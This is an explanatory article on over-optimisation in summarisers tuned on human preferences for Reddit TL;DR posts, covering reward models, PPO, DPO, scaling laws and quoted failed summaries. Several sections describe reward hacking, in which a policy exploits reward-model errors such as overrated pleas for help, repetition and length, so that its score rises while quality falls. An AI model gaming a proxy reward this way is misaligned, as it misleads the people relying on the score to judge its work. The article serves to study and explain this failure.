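# Over-optimisation in preference-tuned summarisers: repetition, over-condensation and contradiction of the source on Reddit TL;DR

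## How a summariser is trained on human preferences

Over-optimisation is a training failure in which a model's score on its objective keeps rising while the quality that the score is meant to measure gets worse. It can happen to any language model tuned on human preferences, including a summariser. In preference tuning, people read two summaries of the same text and pick the better one, and a training algorithm uses many such choices to change how the model writes. A moderate amount of this training improves the summaries, but too much can produce a model that repeats itself or contradicts the source text even as its score rises.

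The usual test bed is a collection of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built a dataset, a labelling procedure and a training pipeline around these posts at OpenAI, and later studies of summarisers borrow heavily from all three. The 2020 models are long out of date, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, still start from essentially the same training objective.

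### The TL;DR dataset

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary of a sentence or two. Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, collected these summaries from a large crawl of the site when most training data for summarisers came from news articles. Webis (2017), which hosts the corpus, counts about 4 million post-summary pairs from 2006 to 2016, while Stiennon and colleagues report about 3 million posts.

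The researchers discarded most of the dataset. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, follow-up posts with titles like "Update", posts on topics such as graphic sex or suicide, and everything outside a whitelist of forums that a general reader could follow. They also removed posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That left 287,790 posts, which they used for reinforcement learning, since that stage needs no human summary. For the supervised stage, they kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. This final set has 123,169 posts, about 5% of them held out for validation. More than half come from a single forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds concern relationships in some way. In a typical post, a person asks strangers what to do about a partner, so a summary needs to preserve who did what to whom and the question at the end.

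Summary length is limited because it is hard to separate from judged quality. A longer summary can cover more of the post. OpenAI reported that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the tuned models came to write summaries of the maximum allowed length. If the Reddit posters' summaries had been much shorter than the models', a high preference rate might have reflected little except length. Keeping both within the same narrow range let the researchers compare them at equal length. The lower limit also excluded summaries under 16 tokens, which were usually poor. The team's scoring model later rated the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points worse on average, which they estimated made them about 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison.

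The length limit does not apply to the summaries that people compared. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the 2020 work, reports that the longest summary in the comparison data had 169 tokens, while the longest in the supervised data had 53 under the same tokeniser. The median chosen summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected summary had 30. An algorithm that trains directly on the comparisons therefore sees some summaries about three times as long as any the supervised model learned from.

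### What the labelers judged

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that gives a faithful idea of the post to someone who has only the summary. About 80 contractors applied this standard in two exercises.

In the first exercise, labelers compared two summaries of a post. They wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, then read it and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. These judgments became the training data. In the second exercise, which was used to evaluate finished models, labelers scored each summary from 1 to 7 on four axes.

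- **Coverage:** how much of the important information the summary contains, including the purpose of the post, such as a request for advice.
- **Accuracy:** whether its statements match the post.
- **Coherence:** how easy it is to understand on its own.
- **Overall quality:** how well it represents the post, all things considered.

On the accuracy axis, a summary can score at most 5 if it contains any statement that is absent from the post or contradicts it. A low accuracy score therefore does not show whether the summary invented a detail or contradicted the post, although a contradiction is usually the worse mistake.

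The axes can also conflict. In one post that Stiennon and colleagues reproduce, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress and worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offence. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this case because it was difficult, but disagreement was common. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, and most comparisons went to only one labeler. Training on a preference pair (two summaries of one post, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected) uses the labeler's choice but not the reasons for it.

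### From imitation to a reward model

Training begins with imitation. Developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on the authors' summaries by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $x$ is a post, $y$ its summary, $|y|$ the number of tokens in the summary, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The sum in brackets equals $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the whole summary. Training with this loss produces the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the loss does not distinguish between a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and that it rewards the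 model for imitating bad summaries as well as good ones.

The team then collected preference pairs. They sampled summaries from the supervised model, from tuned models as they became available, and from the TL;DRs that Reddit posters wrote for their own posts, and sent them to labelers to compare. The team reported 64,832 comparisons, while the training split that Huang and colleagues used has 92,858.

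The third step turns these choices into a number. A reward model takes a post and a summary and outputs a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Developers build it from the supervised model by adding a layer with a single output. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference in score:

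$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected summary. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing in this loss, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores afterwards to give the authors' summaries an average of zero.

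In an example from Huang and colleagues, a Reddit user who has been with a girlfriend for five years has developed feelings for a friend, has admitted it under pressure, and wants the feelings to stop. The reward model scored the user's own TL;DR at −1.7, a supervised model's summary at −3.4 and a preference-tuned model's summary at 2.9. The gap between the two models' summaries implies that labelers would pick the tuned one more than 99% of the time, but that figure is unreliable because reward models of that size agreed with labelers on only about 69% of held-out comparisons. The tuned summary also says "I love her deeply", and a reader who hasn't seen the post cannot tell whether "her" is the girlfriend or the friend.

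### Raising the score with PPO

In the last step the summariser itself changes. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, repeats a short cycle: the model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of better-than-expected summaries more probable, with a cap on how much one update can profit from changing any token's probability. The quantity it maximises is the reward-model score minus a penalty:

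$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\Lambda(x,y), \qquad \Lambda(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

$\pi_\theta$ is now the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model. The logarithm $\Lambda(x,y)$ is the log-ratio. It is positive when a summary has become more probable than it was before tuning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that change. Averaged over the summaries that the tuned model writes, the log-ratio becomes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, so the objective as a whole is

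$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto one way of writing and to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. They set $\beta$ to 0.05 and ran the cycle on a million sampled summaries. At that setting, the penalty for any single summary is small. A summary that becomes 100 times more probable loses $0.05 \times \log 100 \approx 0.23$ points, while the two models' summaries in the example above differ by six points.

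The original models always stopped within 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that the original team sampled exactly 48 tokens, cut the text at the first end marker, and replaced the score with −1 if no marker appeared.

Labelers preferred summaries from the tuned 1.3B model (1.3 billion parameters) to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size reached 43%. A tuned 6.7B model reached 70%. Length accounted for part of that preference. A regression that predicted the labeler's choice from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of lengths put the figure at 65% for summaries of equal length. Of the four axes, coverage improved most, and 45% of the 6.7B model's summaries got a perfect overall score, against 20% for the supervised model. Only 23% of the posters' TL;DRs did, so beating them is a modest standard. The gain held up in the 2024 reproduction,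 where GPT-3.5, a language model acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the posters' nearly 80% of the time, though that figure is not directly comparable with one from human judges.

### DPO: the same objective without a separate reward model

PPO needs three or four large models in memory and newly generated summaries at every training step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains directly on the preference pairs. DPO follows from the objective above in four steps.

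First, fix a post $x$ and ask which distribution over summaries maximises the objective for a reward $r$. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the objective for any model $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each summary's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

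Second, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Third, put this into the Bradley–Terry model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible summary and nobody can compute it, but it is the same for both summaries of a post and cancels in the difference. Fourth, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training and make the observed choices as probable as possible:

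$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward-model loss again, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the score. The summariser doubles as its own reward model.

The equivalence holds for the ideal solution, but actual training can behave differently. With $\beta = 0.05$, the difference between the two log-ratios must reach about 44 before the implied probability of the right choice is 90%, so training must multiply the odds of the chosen summary against the rejected one by roughly $10^{19}$. An ordinary reward model can reach the same probability by adjusting one output layer. Huang and colleagues suspect this is one reason DPO's implicit scores predicted held-out human choices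 less accurately than an explicit reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds they tried.

### What over-optimisation means

Both PPO and DPO optimise a stand-in for what people want. In the standard account, given by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, training raises a proxy reward that is meant to serve a gold reward, and over-optimisation begins when raising the proxy further lowers the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues define it as the regime where increasing the proxy strictly decreases the true reward.

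That strict definition excludes cases where quality rises, but by less than the score. Suppose the reward-model score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing summaries by score then selects partly for noise, and Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score brings, on average, only $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of a point of quality, or half a point if the variances are equal. The summaries still improve, so noise of this kind cannot by itself explain the declines seen in practice. In the 2024 reproduction, for example, two PPO runs with 1B models achieved a higher penalised reward $R$, but the judge preferred their summaries to the post authors' own less than 20% of the time.

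DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no reward score that could rise while quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) concede that over-optimisation is therefore not well defined for such methods. They instead plot a judge's preferences against KL divergence and find the same rise and fall. The measured objective in DPO is thus the loss on the preference pairs, and over-optimisation means that further training on that loss makes the summaries worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

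Over-optimisation differs from overfitting in the ordinary sense, though people often use "overfitting" for both. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes models that "overfit to the reward function", and Stiennon and colleagues used the word too. Overfitting ordinarily means a gap between a model's results on its training data and on new data, using the same measure. Over-optimisation is a gap between two measures, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a mismatch between the training metric and the evaluations of interest. An overfitted summariser loses its high reward-model score on new posts, while an over-optimised one can keep that score and still write summaries that readers reject. Over-optimisation also doesn't require repeated training on the same data, since the DPO models of 2024 often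 deteriorated before they had gone through the preference pairs once.

The two problems are connected through the reward model, which learns from a limited number of comparisons and can fit them badly. Aouad and colleagues work out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further from the reference model brings no further gain and risks a decline. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the experiments used general chat prompts with a large reward model in place of people. The work therefore supports limiting the divergence but does not establish the right limit for Reddit summaries.

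The supervised model also makes mistakes, so a bad summary from a tuned model is not by itself evidence of over-optimisation. A fair test compares the two models on the same posts, under the same sampling settings, and looks for errors that became more frequent. Repetition can appear before any tuning. For the post about the girlfriend and the friend, Huang and colleagues also print the output of the base model, which had not been trained on posters' summaries or preference pairs. It generates a sentence telling the poster that they are not in a relationship, then repeats variations of that sentence until it runs out of tokens.

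## Two posts and the summaries that went wrong

Preference-tuned models can loop like that base model and can fail in other ways. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) prints two Reddit posts, each with summaries by three tuned models. One model repeats itself until its summary is longer than the post, and another asserts something the post denies.

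The paper proposes SamPO, a variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of sampled tokens from the chosen and rejected summaries. It is meant to stop DPO from producing ever longer text. The examples compare an extended version of SamPO with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, which scores a summary by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model.

### The experiment behind the examples

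All the TL;DR models started from Pythia-2.8B, an open 2.8-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned it for one pass through the data to imitate the summary that labelers had preferred in each pair, whereas OpenAI's supervised model had learned from the posters' own TL;DRs. Lu and colleagues then tuned their model on about 92,800 preference pairs, using DPO, SamPO or one of several rival methods.

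The test used 256 posts drawn at random from the evaluation data. Each model wrote its summaries at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reports higher TL;DR win rates at lower temperatures. GPT-4 then compared each summary with the supervised model's summary of the same post. Its instructions were to pick the one that better covered the most important points without unimportant or irrelevant details, and they described a good summary as "both precise and concise". The prompt included no instruction about factual errors or the poster's feelings.

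| Method | How it differs from DPO | Win rate against the supervised model | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative SamPO | SamPO, with the reference model updated during training | 73.58% | 49.54 |
| Iterative DPO | Reference model updated during training | 73.58% | 66.65 |
| SamPO | Equal numbers of sampled tokens from both summaries | 65.71% | 69.52 |
| DPO | – | 60.98% | 53.80 |
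| Length-normed DPO | Extra term that discourages length | 58.13% | 47.34 |
| BCO | Aims to reduce the effect of noisy preference pairs | 50.62% | 42.93 |
| TDPO | KL constraint at each token | 47.76% | 45.60 |
| Hybrid DPO+SFT | Continues to imitate chosen summaries | 45.68% | 41.43 |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token, no reference model | 33.33% | 31.90 |

With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 60% has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the gap between SamPO and DPO. Only SimPO did clearly worse than the supervised model. None of the nine percentages corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 256, so the number of usable verdicts was probably different. If it was smaller, the margins are wider.

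Lu and colleagues write that SamPO and Iterative SamPO achieved the highest win rates, but Iterative DPO ties with Iterative SamPO to the second decimal. Those two differ in length, with Iterative DPO averaging 67 tokens and Iterative SamPO 50. Plain SamPO wrote the longest summaries of all, which is odd for a method meant to curb long outputs. SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens, which is short for this table but matches the median length of the summaries people preferred in the comparison data, so length alone cannot explain why they lost two comparisons in three.

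The training settings may explain part of this. SimPO collapsed in the team's trials with a β of 0.1 and three epochs, so they used the β of 2.5 that its inventors had recommended. For the other methods, they report a β of 0.1 in the text but 0.5 for TL;DR in their list of settings, so it is unclear how tightly training held those models to the reference model.

### The student who had hardly slept

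In the first post, a student has taken four tests in a week and has two more within four days. The student felt overwhelmed and had a breakdown, which wasted more time. After five days on about three hours of sleep plus naps, the student has just slept for 15 hours. The student asks whether it is better to sleep without an alarm until waking naturally or to get eight hours and drink coffee when tired, and whether one such week carries any serious health risk.

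| Model | Length (words) | Excerpt | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 113 | "I got about 3 hours of sleep" | Correctly keeps most of the details |
| SimPO | about 40 | "busy semester schedule + lack of sleep = wasted time" | Omits too many details and replaces connecting words with a formula |
| Iterative SamPO | 110 | "Got about 3 hours of sleep" | Keeps the key details and trims redundant ones |

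The DPO model kept most of the details, but only because it copied them. Its output is 113 of the post's roughly 160 words, verbatim from the sentence about three hours of sleep to the final question. Iterative SamPO copied the same passage but dropped three words: "I", "about" and "continuous". Lu and colleagues give the last of these cuts, from "5 continuous days" to "5 days", as an example of trimming. Neither output is much of a summary, but both are more than twice as long as the average for their method, so they are not typical.

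The criticism of SimPO is better supported. SimPO's summary omits both of the student's options and replaces them with the question of whether to continue the "sleeping routine unchanged or adjust accordingly". Someone reading only the summary cannot tell what the adjustment would be, so they cannot give the advice the student wanted. The summary is also repetitive, mentioning wasted time and health risks twice each in about 40 words.

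Some of its words run together, as in "timedays" and "studyinghealth". Typesetting seems to have dropped the slashes, since one of the Iterative SamPO summaries also contains "andor". The joined words are therefore weak evidence of degeneration, where output breaks down as text.

All three models left out the breakdown and the feeling of being overwhelmed. The student wrote "Back to the point" straight afterwards, so the omission could be justified, but a reader would not learn from any of these summaries that the week had been more than tiring.

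### Eight years of dreams

The second poster has dreamed for eight years about a woman from high school. The two were interested in each other at the time, but nothing came of it. The poster is very happy in the dreams and devastated on waking. Now in a "fairly good relationship", the poster knows that the woman is single and had an enjoyable lunch with her a little over a year ago. Pursuing her seems delusional to the poster, who says outright that the dreams are not sexual and ends the post without asking for anything.

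| Model | Length (words) | Excerpt | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 180 | "I am devastated when I wake up" (five times) | Repeats sentences excessively and degenerates |
| SimPO | 27 | "recurring sexual dreams" | Condenses too much and contradicts the post |
| Iterative SamPO | 53 | "dreams about her for 8 years that are very upsetting" | Clear and faithful, and captures the emotional conflict |

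The post has about 130 words, so DPO's summary is longer than the text it summarises. Its first three sentences alone would have made a passable summary, except that they reduce eight years of dreams to "a dream". The model then repeats the same three statements over and over, at one point merging two sentences into "I am in a relationship because I am in a good relationship". Always taking the most probable token makes such loops more likely, so a different decoding setting might have avoided this one.

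SimPO makes a different kind of error by contradicting the post. The poster wrote "They aren't sexual dreams", but the summary opens by calling them sexual, which changes how a stranger would read the rest. The next sentence says the poster woke up devastated after a "seemingly ideal lunch date", but the dreams caused the distress, and the lunch was more than a year earlier.

The praise for Iterative SamPO is too generous. Its summary describes the dreams as upsetting, but the poster's difficulty is that the dreams are happy and end on waking. It also leaves out the two facts that create the conflict, that the woman is single and that the current relationship is a good one. DPO's looping summary includes both. Iterative SamPO adds that the poster has "recently started a relationship" and would like advice on coping, neither of which is in the post. Its summary is still the most readable of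 the three, and the only one that neither loops nor contradicts the poster.

### How far two examples reach

Lu and colleagues chose the examples and wrote the assessments, which rate their own method best. They give a GPT-4 ranking for the dialogue examples in the same appendix, but only their own commentary for the two Reddit posts. The study's human annotators worked on a different task, rating a much larger model on reading comprehension, logic and role play.

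The choice of models also favours SamPO. The examples compare Iterative SamPO with ordinary DPO, although Iterative DPO was the natural comparison and had the same win rate. They also include no summary from the supervised model, so readers can't tell whether preference tuning caused the loop or the false statement about the dreams.

The examples also don't show how often such failures happen. Neither do the win rates, since GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the supervised model's 61% of the time even though one of them could loop for 180 words. The average length gives a rough upper limit. A 180-word summary has at least 180 tokens, and DPO's summaries averaged 54, so at most 30% of them can have been that long. Reaching 30% would require all the others to be empty. If the others averaged 32 tokens, like a typical chosen summary, the share would be about 15%, and not every long summary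 is a loop (the copied post about sleep was not).

Counting the failures properly would mean reading the outputs. *SamPO*, the first author's collection of released models (Junrulu, 2024), includes the Iterative SamPO model for TL;DR but not the DPO or SimPO models. Anyone who wants to count the errors of those two would have to retrain them from the published code.

More recent work suggests that the same method can fail in different ways. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained an 8B model to answer multiple-choice questions about stories from memory, using preference pairs in which the rejected answers were on average two to three and a half times as long as the chosen ones. SamPO's outputs shrank to two words that gave only the letter of the answer. Accuracy did not fall (57.3%, against 56.2% before preference tuning) because such questions need only a letter, but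 a two-word summary of a Reddit post would be useless. With the method that Yamamoto and Kawahara propose, 14% of answers ran to the length limit by the end of training. One of these repeated the same sentence 23 times, so loops are not limited to small models from 2024.

### Four failures to keep apart

Lu and colleagues use "over-optimizes" for SimPO's missing details and "degeneration" for DPO's loop. Neither example includes a record of quality during training, so neither can show over-optimisation in the strict sense. The examples do show distinct errors, which need separate names because each requires a different check.

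*Repetition* means that a summary includes the same information more than once. DPO's summary of the dreams is the clear example. A person, or a simple program that counts repeated phrases, can detect repetition without checking the post.

*Over-condensation* is shortening that removes what a reader needs to understand the post correctly. It concerns content rather than word count, since SimPO's summaries are of ordinary length on average. In the post about sleep, the summary left out the choice between two plans. Lu and colleagues give another example, in which a preferred summary states that a 20-year-old man has met a 16-year-old girl online. SimPO's version has only "Age gap", which omits the fact that would matter most to anyone giving advice.

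A *source contradiction* is a statement that contradicts what the poster wrote, such as the one about sexual dreams. Over-condensation can cause it, since dropping the word "aren't" is enough, but a long summary can contain one too. An unsupported addition is different because the post neither states it nor rules it out. For example, the poster's relationship could be recent, but the poster never wrote that it was.

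*Loss of emotional content* means that the poster's feelings disappear or lose their connection to what caused them. It is the hardest of these failures to judge, because a summary can omit a feeling for good reason, or keep the right word and still get the feeling wrong. DPO's and SimPO's summaries of the second post both use "devastated", but SimPO's attaches it to a lunch. Iterative SamPO's summary uses the milder "upsetting" and attaches it to the dreams, but leaves out the happiness that makes waking from them so hard.

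## When the reward model stops tracking quality

Unlike the two Reddit examples, a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues shows how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. They used PPO to train a series of summarisers, each with a different penalty coefficient β, against the same reward model. Human labelers then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own TL;DRs.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. As β fell further, the reward model predicted ever higher preference rates, but labelers' actual preference rates fell behind the predictions and then dropped. At the lowest values of β, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

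The reward model in this experiment was an early 1.3B version. By the team's counts, only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 training comparisons included a summary written by a PPO model, and all of those summaries came from a single model that had barely moved from its starting point. The team's list of PPO models shows how strongly β controls how far a model moves.

| Reward model | β | KL divergence from the supervised model |
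|---|---|---|
| First version, 1.3B | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Early version used in the experiment, 1.3B | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Same | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Same | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Final version, 1.3B | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| Final version, 6.7B | 0.05 | 14.0 |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the model's KL divergence from the supervised model fivefold. The model whose samples the team printed had a much higher divergence, 250. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5.2 per token, which means a typical token was about 180 times as probable as under the supervised model. At a divergence of 19, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.5.

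### Eight summaries in the same voice

One poster, a 28-year-old in San Jose, wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Another poster had waited a month for a fridge repair, which the model summarised as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". All eight printed summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and a final plea ending in "pls". Six mention a compromise that somebody tried or offered. The team had filtered the more profane TL;DRs out of the supervised data, so the model is unlikely to have learned this style from them.

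Stiennon and colleagues remark that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. Most do, but one describes a girlfriend "obsessively snooping through personal stuff", whereas the poster's own TL;DR describes her covering her tracks on social networks.

These summaries repeat one another, whereas DPO's summary of the dreams looped within a single text. The repetition becomes obvious only when a reader puts several summaries side by side, and a program that looks for repeated phrases within each summary would miss it.

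### Which errors earned a high score

The team also tested its final reward models on pairs in which one summary was meant to be better. The percentages below show how often the models scored that summary higher.

| Intended winner | Intended loser | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Post title | The same title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
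| Poster's TL;DR (r/tifu only) | The same TL;DR plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Poster's TL;DR | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Poster's TL;DR | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Poster's TL;DR | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

Both reward models correctly identified what a post was about and nearly always penalised summaries that reversed people's roles. But the 6.7B model scored a title written twice above the same title written once in about 40% of cases, even though the repetition adds nothing. The smaller model did much better on this test, so scaling up the reward model did not remove every error.

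The smaller model failed on the added question instead. On r/tifu, people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, but the 1.3B model scored the version with "What should I do?" higher about two times in three. Since a typical post in the dataset does ask for advice, a reward model could easily learn to score the question highly, even on posts where it doesn't belong. The pleas for help in the over-optimised summaries fit this explanation, although those summaries were optimised against a different reward model.

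Length is the other recurring problem. The 6.7B model favoured the poster's TL;DR over two copied sentences 73.8% of the time, but over three copied sentences only 56.4% of the time. The third sentence also adds information, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a length bias. A cleaner test used summaries that labelers had edited to improve them. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7B model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and a second group of labelers 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, the labelers preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the model only 66.0% (62.6% in the paper's main text).

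People also favoured the longer edits, by 12 points, and the reward model's gap was roughly twice as large. The averages imply that about three quarters of the improving edits added length. Length is therefore a useful clue to quality in ordinary data, so a reward model that relies on it will often be right.

None of this shows that the final tuned models had passed the turning point. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, but only 62.3% of the time on pairs from the tuned model. Labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, with a standard error of about six points on the second figure. The reward model may therefore have agreed with labelers less often because the tuned model's summaries were closer in quality and harder to rank, rather than because it had stopped tracking quality.

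### How PPO turns a scoring error into a habit

A reward model that scores one odd phrase too highly can still rank existing summaries well, because the phrase rarely appears in them, but PPO makes the phrase more common.

Suppose that "pls help" adds $\delta$ undeserved points to the score of any summary, and that summaries with and without it are otherwise alike. The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective scales each summary's probability in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of seeing the phrase change by

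$$\frac{\text{odds after tuning}}{\text{odds before tuning}} = e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

If the supervised model uses the phrase in one summary out of 10,000, an error of half a point with β at 0.05 gives a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the phrase ends up in 69% of summaries. An error of a tenth of a point gives a factor of only about 7, and the phrase stays rare. With the half-point error, doubling β to 0.10 cuts the share of summaries containing the phrase to 1.5%.

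PPO gradually learns to use a phrase that the reward model overrates. Once a summary happens to contain the phrase and scores highly, the phrase appears more often in the next batch, giving PPO more chances to reinforce it. The reward model stays fixed during the run, so it repeats the same error every time. PPO can't reinforce a phrase that never appears, but even a phrase that occurs in one in 10,000 summaries would appear about 100 times in a million samples without any reinforcement.

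The calculation also explains why the samples sound alike. Every update can reinforce an error that applies to any post, so training strengthens it more than an error that works only for posts about fridges.

### Best-of-N selection and ROUGE

Best-of-N selection optimises a score without changing the summariser. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with up to 2,048 candidates, using several reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

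Labelers' preference for summaries selected by ROUGE peaked earlier, and at a substantially lower level, than their preference for summaries selected by any of the reward models. Over-optimisation therefore occurs with a fixed formula for word overlap as well as with learned reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summariser improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries and about 50% on the tuned model's, which is no better than chance.

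Best-of-N stays much closer to the starting point than PPO does. Its KL divergence from the supervised model is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{BoN}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which gives 3.2 for 64 candidates and only 6.6 for 2,048. Reaching the 19 of the heavily tuned PPO model would take almost 500 million candidates per post. Best-of-N can still pick a bad summary, but only one that the supervised model had some realistic chance of writing. At the same average reward-model score, though, labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality. The score that a method has reached thus says more about the quality of its summaries than the distance it has travelled.

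### Curves for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to this pattern in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6B reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2B language model against each proxy and scored the results with the 6B model.

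With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the judge's reward followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The starting model has a reward of zero. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak of the first curve at $d = a/2b$, and the curve returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Past the peak, then, there is some way to go before the model is worse than if nobody had tuned it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict results with 60,000. The other formula can't be right very near the starting point, where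 it gives an infinite slope.

Larger proxy reward models delayed the fall in true reward. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons, and training on the same data four times did not improve the reward. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

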